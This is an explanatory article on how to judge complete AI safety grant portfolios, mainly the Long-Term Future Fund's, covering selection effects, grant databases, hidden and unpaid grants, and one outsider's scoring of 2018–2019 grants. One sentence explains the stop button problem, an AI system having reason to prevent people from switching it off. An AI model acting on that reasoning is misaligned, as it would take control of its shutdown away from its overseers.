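# Evaluating complete AI safety grant portfolios

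## Why a list of successes says little about a funder

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Philanthropic grants pay for a good part of it, from student stipends and podcasts to whole research organisations. When donors ask what the grants achieve, a fund usually names a few projects that went well, or a critic names a few that achieved nothing. Evaluating a complete portfolio means judging every grant, successful or not, that a funder made in a stated round, period or programme. The total number of those grants is the denominator of the funder's success rate.

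### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made mostly small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. It was part of EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money. According to EA Funds, LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Spending varied a lot. The fund paid out about $12 million in 2022, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), an appeal for donations that two of its managers published under their forum names. It paid out $5.4 million in the eleven months to March 2024.

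The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with a seed grant of about $1 million and a new team. The managers chose not to hand over the old name. The old fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team should earn its own. Even a complete score of the old grants would therefore be a limited guide to the new fund.

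Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until recently, is far larger. It has committed $1 billion for 2026 to charities that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, which gives an idea of its scale, though that money is not for AI safety. Open Philanthropy also supplied around 40% of LTFF's funding in 2022.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) S-Process, evaluators rank projects and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Funders have distributed more than $100 million this way. SFF's recent gifts include $1.6 million in matching money for the December 2025 fundraiser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). In 2017, Open Philanthropy reviewed all 37 projects funded through an AI safety research grant competition run by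 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

### What the success stories leave out

Suppose one funder has made 10 grants and another has made 100, and each has had three successes. If both publish a report with their three success stories, the reports will look the same, although the first funder succeeded with 30% of its grants and the second with 3%.

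This distortion is a selection effect. The cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they are almost no evidence of how the funder's grants usually turn out. Even if every story is accurate and well documented, the reader learns only that the funder had at least three successes.

The 2023 appeal by Linch and calebp contains a real list of this kind. It highlights five LTFF grants:

- $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) with experienced mentors
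- $200,000 for David Krueger's research group at the University of Cambridge
- $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where people bet play money
- $72,000 for a retreat for the winners of an alignment research contest
- $23,544 for twelve episodes of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk

The four grants other than Krueger's also appear in the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). LTFF paid out 327 grants in that period, worth $12.16 million. The four make up 1.2% of the grants and 5.0% of the money. Counting Krueger's in the same period would raise the shares to 1.5% and 6.7%. The four are also unusually large, averaging about $153,000 against $37,000 across all 327, so they are a poor guide even to the kind of grant the fund normally made.

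A fund does not have to be good to fill such a list. If each grant independently had a one-in-fifty chance of success, a fund that made 327 grants would have a 78% chance of at least five successes. LTFF's actual success rate may have been many times higher, but the list would look the same.

Linch and calebp never claimed, though, that the five were typical, and they linked to the fund's public grants. In a later payout report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues instead describe seven grants picked for interest and range, report what came of several of them, and acknowledge where the fund's own managers disagreed. That is much more useful to a donor, but it still covers only seven of the period's 141 grants.

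### One failed video game

Critics create the same problem when they select only failures. A fund that succeeded with 90% of 327 grants would still have about 33 failures, enough for a critic to write a damning article.

The best-known example appeared in June 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Nicolae (2024) went through the EA Funds grants database out of curiosity, and *Review of Past Grants* opens with a $100,000 LTFF grant from July 2022. The grant funded Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem. An AI system built to pursue a goal may have reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

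Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game online apart from the grant entry. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator, in 2020, but had since abandoned it and published its source code. He also doubted that the stop button game would have been worth the money even if it had been released, since popular videos from 2017 already explained the idea.

The post then makes a much bigger claim, that Nicolae had found "numerous other cases, many even worse": digital creators who had made barely any content, people who needed a lot of money to change careers, and independent researchers with no published papers. He gave no list or count. He said he picked the game because it involved a company rather than an individual, which was considerate but doesn't make the case representative. A member of the fund's staff asked him for his record of the other cases,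 to compare with the fund's internal progress reports.

The grant's primary evaluator agreed in the comments that the grant looked bad in retrospect, though the developer might still publish something, and said he probably would not make it again. He added that the fund made the grant at the peak of a period when money was abundant and good opportunities were hard to find, that most early software ventures produce nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering at market salaries.

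The fund's own figures give some support to the point about abundant money. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the stricter bar LTFF adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. But a low bar only explains why the fund took weaker bets. It does not show that the game was a reasonable bet, and one commenter guessed that it fell short even of the earlier, lower bar.

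The same payout report lists both the chosen successes (the SERI MATS grant and the retreat) and the chosen failure (the video game). Readers can see from it that neither the successes nor the failure covers much of the fund's work.

| Source | Grants shown | Grants in the period | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch and calebp, highlights found in the payout report | 4 | 327 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
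| Bergal and colleagues, highlights | 3 | 327 | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, highlights | 7 | 141 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Nicolae, the video game | 1 | 327 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

To remedy this, one commenter asked for an analysis of a "fair" sample, meaning one that nobody had picked to suit a conclusion in either direction. The commenter avoided the word "random" to leave open whether large grants should count for more than small ones. Another person in the thread pointed out that one such analysis already existed, Nuño Sempere's 2021 scoring of LTFF grants.

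### Hits-based giving

The usual defence of a grant like the one for the video game is hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that are likely to fail in the hope that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. EA Funds describes its new fund this way, and tells donors to expect little or nothing from most grants and an occasional "home run" that justifies the whole portfolio.

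The idea also shapes individual decisions. Zhang and colleagues write that LTFF leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because the managers thought grants that everyone mildly likes are less likely to become hits. One example was a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a non-profit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for the field. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, and two others who had studied it in detail doubted that it met the bar for funding, but it passed when the managers voted.

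If a fund really works this way, neither a single failure nor a handful of successes reveals much about its overall record. The successes have to make up for all the other grants, and a donor cannot tell whether they do without knowing what those grants were. One critic in the thread complained that hits-based giving had made it impossible to call anything a mistake, so the fund had nothing to learn from. Another commenter, more sympathetic to the approach, wanted funders to label their long shots in advance, so that nobody could sort the grants afterwards to flatter or embarrass the fund. The same person suggested spending about 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that gives away $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 for a review covering three years of grants.

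The commenter who wanted a fair sample made a further objection, which seems right. When a grant pays someone to make a game, the game should be fairly likely to get made, even though nobody can predict whether it will change minds, and research can fail for honest reasons. The evaluator's remark about software ventures weakens this objection a little, but someone would still have to count how often LTFF's grantees delivered what the fund had paid for.

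### Four meanings of "success"

An evaluator must first decide what to count. People arguing over the video game often conflated four separate questions: whether the grantee did the work, whether the work produced anything, whether the product changed anything, and whether all this would have happened without the grant.

Even the question about effort can be hard to answer. The video game's primary evaluator thought the developer had not done very much with the grant, but someone else answering for the fund believed the developer had put in the promised hours. Outsiders who find no game cannot tell which of the two is right.

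Products are easier to check. LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for a study of how language models follow instructions, and Zhang and colleagues could point to a published paper and a benchmark, a standard test that other researchers can use. These are discernible results, meaning products or changes that an evaluator can find and connect to the grant. A grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid is a borderline case. They received $40,000 to turn their online write-ups about steering language models into conference publications. They produced two preprints, but as far as the report's lead author knew, no conference or journal had yet accepted either. An evaluator would record a success if the criterion were a paper, but not yet if it were the conference publications promised in the grant's title.

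Judging whether a product changed anything takes expertise, and experts disagree. LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. His team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In Zhang and colleagues, the lead author counted work of this kind, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field who saw a draft strongly objected. This person thought that only Anthropic's similar work, published at about the same time, had strong enough evidence to justify further research by others. The lead author found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and admitted not having the technical knowledge to settle it.

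A similar dispute arose in the video game thread, where neither side had survey data. *Universal Paperclips*, an earlier game about a runaway AI, drew more than 450,000 players in its first eleven days. One LTFF staff member knew of almost no lasting effect from it. The evaluator of the stop button grant replied that he knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

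The last question concerns counterfactual impact, or what the grant changed compared with what would have happened without it. Linch and calebp thought it fairly likely that any one of the projects they highlighted would have found money in some form anyway. Occasionally a fund learns what would have happened without its grant. While LTFF was considering a year's stipend for an anonymous biosecurity researcher, the applicant secured outside funding for most of the year, and LTFF paid only a $17,000 top-up.

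Usually the managers have to guess. When the AI safety company Conjecture asked for $72,827 to hold a workshop in Japan, Caleb Parikh, who assessed the request, worried that organisations with flexible budgets have an incentive to present their most attractive project and then spend the money this frees on something worse. He also had doubts about giving the company more influence. In the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, he valued the grant at about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been worth, and warned that the discount was not particularly reliable. The workshop took place, and Conjecture later told him that some of the Japanese attendees were thinking of founding an alignment organisation. An evaluator who saw only those outcomes would have no way to check the concerns that led Parikh to discount the grant by about three quarters.

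## Grant databases: what they list and what they leave out

Coefficient Giving and EA Funds both publish searchable grant databases, and outside analyses of their portfolios usually start there. The databases show who received money and roughly what it was for. They have no field for a grant's results and don't list rejected applicants.

In April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* held 1,591 grants from 2017 to 2025. Visitors can filter them by fund, date, grantee and size, and download the list as a spreadsheet. The list covers all four EA Funds, so anyone interested only in LTFF has to remove the grants for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism movement. EA Funds describes the listed grants as ones it has "recommended", so they may not all have been paid.

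Each Open Philanthropy entry is a short paragraph giving the recipient, amount, purpose and focus area (the funder's label for the cause the grant serves). Many entries also give the grant's length and the date of any earlier support. In a typical entry, Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years to Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, for its AI safety research. An evaluator could later check whether Mila had published any such research, but not whether it had done what the funder hoped, because the entry names no project, paper or target.

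The closest thing to an evaluation is a note on a $1,866,559 grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. The note shows that the funder was ending its support, but not whether it was disappointed with the earlier grants or had some other reason to stop.

### Analyses of the Open Philanthropy list

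Without results to analyze, analysts have studied grant amounts. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) took the 107 grants whose focus area was "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", converted the amounts to 2020 dollars, and fitted one straight line to the size of individual grants over time and another to the total per year.

Grant size showed no clear trend. The fitted line falls by about $257,000 a year but accounts for only 0.4% of the variation. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least that steep 54% of the time. The fitted line for the annual total rises by about $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021 and accounts for 42% of the variation. Chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 11% of the time, which is weak evidence of growth, and the line was fitted to only seven yearly totals. Grilo subtracted this 11% from 100% and reported about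 90% confidence that annual giving had grown. But the 11% is calculated by assuming there is no trend, so the result is not the probability that giving grew.

Grilo also extended the line to predict $105 million for 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders in the field, counts 226 public AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, totalling about $400 million, nearly four times Grilo's prediction. Some of the difference arises because the bulletin draws on two of the funder's current programmes, while Grilo used a single focus area. The bulletin's author did not know how much more Coefficient Giving had spent on private AI safety grants.

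A reader asked in the comments whether the grant sizes followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Grilo tested them and found that they clearly did not, but that they were consistent with a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are very large. A portfolio's success rate by number of grants can therefore be very different from its success rate by money.

In October 2024, another analyst spent a few hours sorting the same database by research topic. The analyst filtered for the AI focus area, set aside the policy grants, and assigned the rest to categories such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do). The analyst categorized most grants by name alone and warned that there were definitely errors.

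Technical safety grants in 2024 had totaled $28 million by that point, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Excluding evaluations, spending fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. The analyst concluded that very few of the grants went directly to making AI systems safe.

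That is a reasonable criticism of what Open Philanthropy chose to fund, though it depends on leaving out the largest category. A donor can't learn from it whether the benchmarks were any good or whether the interpretability grants of 2022 had produced anything useful. The data also don't show why spending dropped. A funder might cut spending on a topic because the earlier work failed, or because it had already paid for several years of work in advance. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a more mundane explanation for low spending in this area. He said the organisation had too few grantmakers and had trouble hiring more, and when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

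No one appears to have published an attempt to score the outcomes of all the AI grants in the Open Philanthropy database. The 2026 bulletin, a later count, also lists only the money and the number of grants.

### Grants under the wrong heading, unpaid grants and late entries

Even the number of grants depends on the source. Grilo noticed that the focus areas in Open Philanthropy's downloadable spreadsheet did not match those on its website. Someone who relied on the spreadsheet's AI risk label would have counted only 3 grants instead of 107.

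Other AI safety grants have a different label everywhere they appear. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.04 million to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which trains engineers for alignment work, and about $739,000 to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre. The database lists both under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so filtering for the AI focus area, as Grilo and the October 2024 analyst did, would miss such grants. The labels also change over time. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*, a third-party copy of one older entry, has the new label "Navigating Transformative AI" above text that still uses the old label.

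Some listed grants are never paid, or were still unpaid when the list came out. Bergal and colleagues report that LTFF recommended $13.0 million between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16 million. Three of the grants they describe in detail, worth a total of $328,840, were still unpaid. Zhang and colleagues report a wider gap for the following eleven months, when the fund recommended $6.29 million and paid out $5.36 million. It accepted 159 applications in that period and paid 141 grants.

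An evaluator who includes unpaid grants when calculating a success rate will count them as failures, since people who never received the money usually have no results to report. The listed amounts can also be wrong. The fund awarded Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford, but he graduated a term early and did not need all of it.

Late entries are harder to notice. Someone who downloaded the EA Funds data in December 2023 found no grants for that year from its Global Health and Development Fund. After EA Funds updated the database, it listed $3.4 million for 2023, and the total for 2022 had risen from $4.8 million to $11 million. A critic using the earlier copy could have wrongly concluded that giving had collapsed. The 2026 bulletin gives only an estimate of LTFF's 2025 spending, about $3 million, partly because the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

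### One project, several grants

Lists can also count the same work more than once. LTFF funded Logan Smith for two years in six-month instalments, but gave Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, a single two-year grant of $100,000. If both researchers do well, Smith adds up to four successes to the fund's record and Kosoy adds one. Counting renewals separately probably raises success rates generally, because a fund is more likely to renew a grant that is going well.

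Two funds sometimes share the cost of a project. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that the fund split the cost of Lucius Caviola's postdoctoral research at Harvard with another EA fund because parts of the research suited each fund. An evaluator who combined the two funds' lists would find two grants for the same postdoc.

The problem is much bigger with regranting, in which a funder gives money to an intermediary who decides where it goes. Manifund, a platform for public grants, gives budgets to individual experts it calls regrantors. Its page *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, takes up five rows because five regrantors supported it, with amounts from $5,000 to $200,000. Other rows are for as little as $50, and a simple count of grants would give each of them the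 same weight as the $200,000 grant.

When money passes through an intermediary, it can also appear in two funders' accounts. Adding Open Philanthropy's 2022 spending to LTFF's could double-count the money that one gave the other. The 2026 bulletin warns of the same overlap in its own totals. This double-counting will come up again as LTFF winds down. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new grant round with several funders. Lightcone Commons and LTFF could both reasonably list the resulting grants.

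A single entry can also cover many decisions. Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny put the money into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The database has one row for this, and a reader cannot tell how many projects the $6 million paid for or how many of them worked.

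### How much of LTFF's portfolio is visible

LTFF publishes more about its grants than most funders do, so it is a good test of how complete a public list can be. Bergal and colleagues report that 52 of the grantees from January 2022 to April 2023 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. These 52 received $1.41 million, or 11.6% of the money the fund paid out. If each received one grant, they account for 15.9% of the grants.

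Both percentages are uncertain. The report counts grants in one place and grantees in the other, and some people received more than one grant. It is also unclear whether all of the $1.41 million had been paid. If that figure includes grants that were recommended but not yet paid, it should be compared with the $13.0 million the fund recommended, which lowers the share to 10.8%.

There is a bigger puzzle in the table of individual grants. It has 261 rows, worth $10.03 million. In 69 of them, worth $2.06 million, the grantee is "Anonymous", with a short description of the work. These cannot simply be the 52 private grantees, because the amounts do not match. The next payout report is clearer about this. In it, Zhang and colleagues separate 25 grantees who appear in the table without their names ($790,251) from 13 for whom the fund published no report at all ($529,819). If the 52 belong to the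 second kind, the accounts for 2022–23 look like this:

| | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Total the fund says it paid | 327 | $12.16M |
| Rows with a named grantee | 192 | $7.97M |
| Rows marked "Anonymous" | 69 | $2.06M |
| Grantees with no public report, at one grant each | 52 | $1.41M |
| Left over | 14 | $0.72M |

Two of the named rows, worth $230,840, are grants the fund had approved but not yet paid. Excluding them raises the remainder to 16 grants and $0.95 million. Multiple grants to the same private grantees could explain the gap in the number of grants, but not in the dollar total.

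The most likely explanation is that the table gives the date of each decision, while the total refers to payments, so a grant that the fund approved in late 2021 and paid in 2022 would be in the total but not in the table. One possible case is a $31,500 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. Bergal and colleagues date it to 2022, but the table has no such row under his name. Nothing here suggests that the fund was hiding anything, but an outsider cannot reconcile the table with the total.

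Of the 327 paid grants, 190 have a name attached (58% of the grants and 64% of the money), and this is the important number for someone trying to score the portfolio. Suppose an evaluator checked all 190 and judged 76 of them successful, or 40%. The true success rate for the whole portfolio would be 23% if the other 137 grants had all failed and 65% if they had all succeeded. Both extremes are very unlikely, but an evaluator cannot narrow the range from the public record alone.

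The hidden grants differ from the visible ones in ways that could matter, so an evaluator who assumes they turned out about as well might be wrong. The 52 private grantees received about $27,000 each, compared with an average of $37,000 for all grants. Commenters on the report guessed that most of them were individuals who did not want their income to be searchable online, or people early in their careers who did not want a public link to effective altruism. Someone answering for the fund said that only a small minority of requests for privacy came from people whose work would be dangerous to publicise. If most of the private grants went to beginners, they may have produced fewer papers than the public ones, and an evaluator would have to decide whether papers were the right thing to expect.

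The fund made privacy easy to get by offering anonymous grants without public reporting in an earlier call for applications, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*. By 2024, Zhang, the lead author of the payout report, had become somewhat less keen on these grants, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funder can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed. Anonymous and unreported grants made up 25% of the money in the period the report covers.

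### Fixing the denominator

An evaluator should decide what counts as a grant before looking at how any of them turned out. Otherwise it is too easy to drop an embarrassing grant because it was "really" part of an earlier one, or to keep it for the opposite reason. At a minimum, the rules should settle:

- whether the period refers to decisions or payments
- whether approved but unpaid grants count
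- whether a renewal is a new grant
- whether money given to an intermediary is one grant or all the grants the intermediary made
- which focus areas to search

These choices can change even a small total. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report (2021) lists 27 grants worth $1,650,795. But the managers expected to get up to $220,000 of that back, had reserved another $26,500 for possible later spending, and had referred two grants totaling $120,000 to private funders. Depending on which of these amounts are counted, the round's total ranges from $1.43 million to $1.80 million. The year can also be ambiguous. On Manifund's regranting page, "2025" is a budget cycle that runs from April 2025 to June 2026, and its largest grant dates from February 2026.

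The next step is to compare the list with the funder's own totals, both the number of grants and the amount of money, and to publish any discrepancies. This takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet for LTFF. It is much harder for Open Philanthropy because its annual review, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), refers to "hundreds of grants" across all its focus areas, which is too vague to check the list against. An outsider can at least search the neighbouring focus areas for AI work, compare the spreadsheet with the website, and save a dated copy of both to detect later additions.

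No check of this kind can cover the private grants. Only the funder can report their outcomes, and it could do so without naming anyone. LTFF could have assigned an outcome code to each of the 52 private grantees and published only the totals, such as how many had delivered what they were paid for. Donors would have to trust the fund's coding, but they would have overall results for the private grants, which made up 12% of the money.

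## Scoring every grant from public traces: the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund named the recipients of its late 2018 and early 2019 grants and gave its reasons for each grant, so these grants are the easiest part of its record for an outsider to score. In June 2021, Nuño Sempere tried to judge them all in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any large donor had already done so.

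### Five outcome codes

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, suggested the study. Sempere evaluated the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something visible. For each grant he ran a brief search on Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post their work. He consulted few people, partly to limit the effort and partly to see how much an outsider could find out. He said he aimed to get 80% of the value in 20% of the time.

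He then gave each grant one of five codes:

| Outcome code | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
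| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

(He gives the unsuccessful grants 13% of the money, which is a rounding slip.)

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He did not want to use things people had told him when nobody was thinking about an evaluation. That is fair to the grantees, but it probably removes some of the grants he knew most about. He does not say which five he left out, but the two grants Gooen received in these rounds, worth $90,000 in total, are obvious candidates.

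The study also covers less than its title suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) payout report lists another $415,697 in grants to 13 grantees, and the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) granted $466,000 to 15 more that November. Together, these grants total nearly as much as the two rounds Sempere covered. One commenter wondered whether his codes hid an enormous success, and suggested Roam Research, a note-taking software company, as a candidate. But Sempere didn't score Roam's $20,000 grant, because it came in the November 2019 round.

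### The AI grants and a missing $20,000

Judging by the purposes stated in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) and *April 2019* (2019) payout reports, 16 of the 28 grants concerned AI. They were worth $457,400, or 45% of the money the fund recommended. One more is borderline, a $27,000 grant to give researchers working on AI safety and other existential risks access to skilled forecasters. The non-AI grants included $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and funding for a forecasting platform, a biosecurity summit, and a psychology postdoc at Harvard.

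Sempere did not break his table down by subject, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the AI grants from it.

Sempere's total is hard to reconcile with the fund's own. His 23 scored and 5 unscored grants add up to 28, worth $998,650. According to the payout reports, the fund paid 5 grants worth $95,500 in the November round and 21 worth $875,150 in the April round, for a total of 26 grants worth $970,650.

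The two extra grants are almost certainly ones the fund recommended in April 2019 but never paid for. One was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel meant to teach scientific thinking, to contestants at mathematics olympiads. The other was $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout among people in effective altruism and related fields. The fund's original announcement, *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decision*, lists both grants and gives a total of $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had to approve the payments, turned down Lee's grant and had not yet decided on Yagudin's when private donors paid for both.

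Adding both grants to the ones the fund paid gives the right number of grants, 28, but a total that is $20,000 too high. Adding only the grant for the books gives the right total, $998,650, but one grant too few. Perhaps Sempere listed Lee's grant without an amount, or left it out and split another grant in two.

The discrepancy slightly affects the success rate. The denominator is 26 if it includes only grants that the fund paid for. The 11 grants that Sempere coded as successful or better would then be 42% of the portfolio, or 35% if both privately funded projects were among the 11 and had to be removed.

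The books and Lee's project also show how hard it is to guess what would happen without a grant. In 2019, a commenter judged that, for 20 of the fund's 23 April recommendations, no individual donor or larger funder would have identified or funded the project. The commenter's dollar totals add up only if both projects were among the 20. Private donors then paid for both. The fund may still deserve some credit, since Lee's donor already knew about her application, but neither project is a good example of one that only LTFF would support. Sempere did not try to score counterfactual impact.

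### One table, several success rates

If the top two codes count as success, 11 of the 23 scored grants succeeded. The rate then depends on what happens to the six grants that Sempere could find little about and the five he left out:

| Rule | By number | By money |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 grants in the table | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Only grants with enough information | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All 28 grants, if every unknown failed | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |
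| All 28 grants, if every unknown succeeded | 22 of 28 (79%) | 81% |

The 65% is a good estimate for the whole portfolio only if the unknown grants turned out about as well as the others, which nobody outside the fund could check. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 39% to 79%, a range too wide to show whether the fund was rather disappointing or very reliable.

Sempere gives "a 30 to 40% success rate". He found this intuitively disappointing but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter's first reaction was that the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Sempere doesn't explain how he got the range, and the rates in his table are above it, at 48% by number of grants and 41% by money. The figures that fit the range best are 39% and 33%, which he would have got by dividing by all 28 grants and so counting every unknown as a failure.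 He may also just have been estimating loosely. Commenters went on to argue about the 30 to 40% figure, not the higher rates in the table.

The unknown grants include 26% of the scored grants but 36% of the money. It would be easy to conclude that the fund's larger grants were harder to trace, but one grant accounts for nearly all of the difference. Assuming Sempere used the fund's published amounts, the $150,000 for CFAR must be among the unknowns. The only other row of the table with more than $150,000 is "more successful than expected", with $178,500, and that already includes $39,000 for Robert Miles, one of the two grantees whose codes Sempere published. CFAR also doesn't fit among the five grants he left out, because the other four would have to add up to $45,000, and no four of the remaining grants do. (There is one loophole. If he entered Lee's grant as zero, CFAR could be among those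 five.)

Excluding CFAR, the unknown grants average about $28,000, slightly less than the $30,000 average of the grants he could judge. CFAR received an unrestricted donation from the fund when it was short of money and might have had to let staff go. An outsider can easily find CFAR's website, but would struggle to tell which jobs the donation saved or what those people then achieved. Learning how this one grant turned out would narrow the dollar-weighted range by 15 percentage points.

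A donor might care less about expectations and simply ask how many grants had a discernible result. The table has at least three possible answers:

- **11 of 23 (48%)**, if only the two successful codes count
- **14 of 23 (61%)**, if "not as successful as hoped for" also counts, since a disappointing project may still have produced something
- **17 of 23 (74%)**, if any outcome counts that Sempere could find and judge, including failure

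The last of these measures how much he could find out. A workshop that took place but went badly and a project that a researcher openly gave up on could both be coded "not successful", but only the workshop left a discernible result. Anyone who quotes a share of LTFF grants with "results" from this study should say which of the three they mean.

### Robert Miles's videos

Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One was the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI alignment. At the time of the grant, the videos on his channel averaged about 20,000 views. Sempere counted 9 videos over the next two years, averaging 107,000 views, and coded the grant "more successful than expected".

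Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, "assuming a grant a year". Nine videos with 107,000 views each have 963,000 views in total. One grant of $39,000 works out at 4 cents a view and two at 8 cents, so neither matches his figure. One grant plus two years of the roughly $12,000 a year that Miles received from Patreon supporters gives 6.5 cents, which rounds to 7, but Sempere only mentions Patreon afterwards.

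He mentions it because the fund should share the credit with Miles's other supporters. He thinks a figure more like 30 cents a view would still be cheap. That is a very cautious adjustment, since it amounts to crediting the fund with only about a quarter of the views. Two grants and two years of Patreon income come to $102,000, or just under 11 cents a view, and the fund would have supplied three-quarters of that money. (Miles probably had some advertising income as well.)

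So the slip in the arithmetic doesn't hurt the case for the grant. A bigger problem is that Miles's audience might have grown without the fund's money. The fund had noted in 2019 that his videos for Computerphile, another YouTube channel, often got more than 100,000 views, so he could reach an audience of that size before the grant. An average over nine videos can also be high because of a single very popular one.

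The fund manager who recommended the grant liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers and wasn't simply after the largest possible audience, so views weren't the main goal either. Sempere agrees that the important question is probably whether the videos lead to new researchers, donors or some wider change in society, but says this is still uncertain and hard to measure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* later argued similarly that a ranking of video creators by watch time used the wrong measure if the aim was to get people to take action.

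The code still seems reasonable if it means that the project went well, because the fund paid for videos, Miles made them, and far more people watched them than before. The code does not show that the grant produced more alignment researchers than expected, because Sempere had no data on that.

### A community centre in Moscow

The other published example is a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a Moscow venue for people interested in effective altruism and rationality (here, the study of how to reason better). The venue's website is in Russian, which Sempere doesn't speak, so he asked Matyuhin directly. According to Matyuhin, the grant kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it could support itself. By 2021 it had moved online and was holding 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere concluded that the case for its impact was much the same as three years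 earlier, and coded it "as successful as expected".

There is enough public information about Kocherga before the grant to test this:

| | Before the grant | In 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Events a month | 40–50 | about 35–52 |
| People a week | roughly 100 attendees | 100–120 registrations |
| Finances | close to profitable | self-supporting |
| Place | a venue in Moscow | Zoom |

Kocherga was about as busy after the grant as before it. The earlier number of events comes from *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, in which Kocherga's organisers also asked for donations to keep operating. The attendance figure comes from the fund's payout report.

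Whether this grant succeeded depends on which of its goals one counts. Matyuhin wanted Kocherga to survive, and it did. He also wanted it to grow into a working model for new communities around the world, and planned to hire two more people and improve the workshops. In his published notes, Sempere mentions some paid online training but doesn't say whether Kocherga hired anyone or other cities copied it. On the evidence he gives, an evaluator who cared mainly about growth could have coded the grant "not as successful as hoped for". That change would lower the success rate from 48% to 43%.

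The fund manager who recommended the grant also hoped that talented people and ideas would flow from Russia to the communities already working on the long-term future, and he thought that most intellectual progress on the problems he could judge would happen in English. Sempere's notes contain nothing about this.

He could have made a stronger case for the grant's counterfactual impact. In *Kocherga's leaflet*, the organiser reports that the EA Meta Fund, the closest match, had turned him down, and LTFF's payout report confirms that LTFF made its grant after that refusal. At least one obvious alternative was therefore unavailable, though Kocherga had also opened a Patreon page and might have survived on small donations.

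### Expected by whom?

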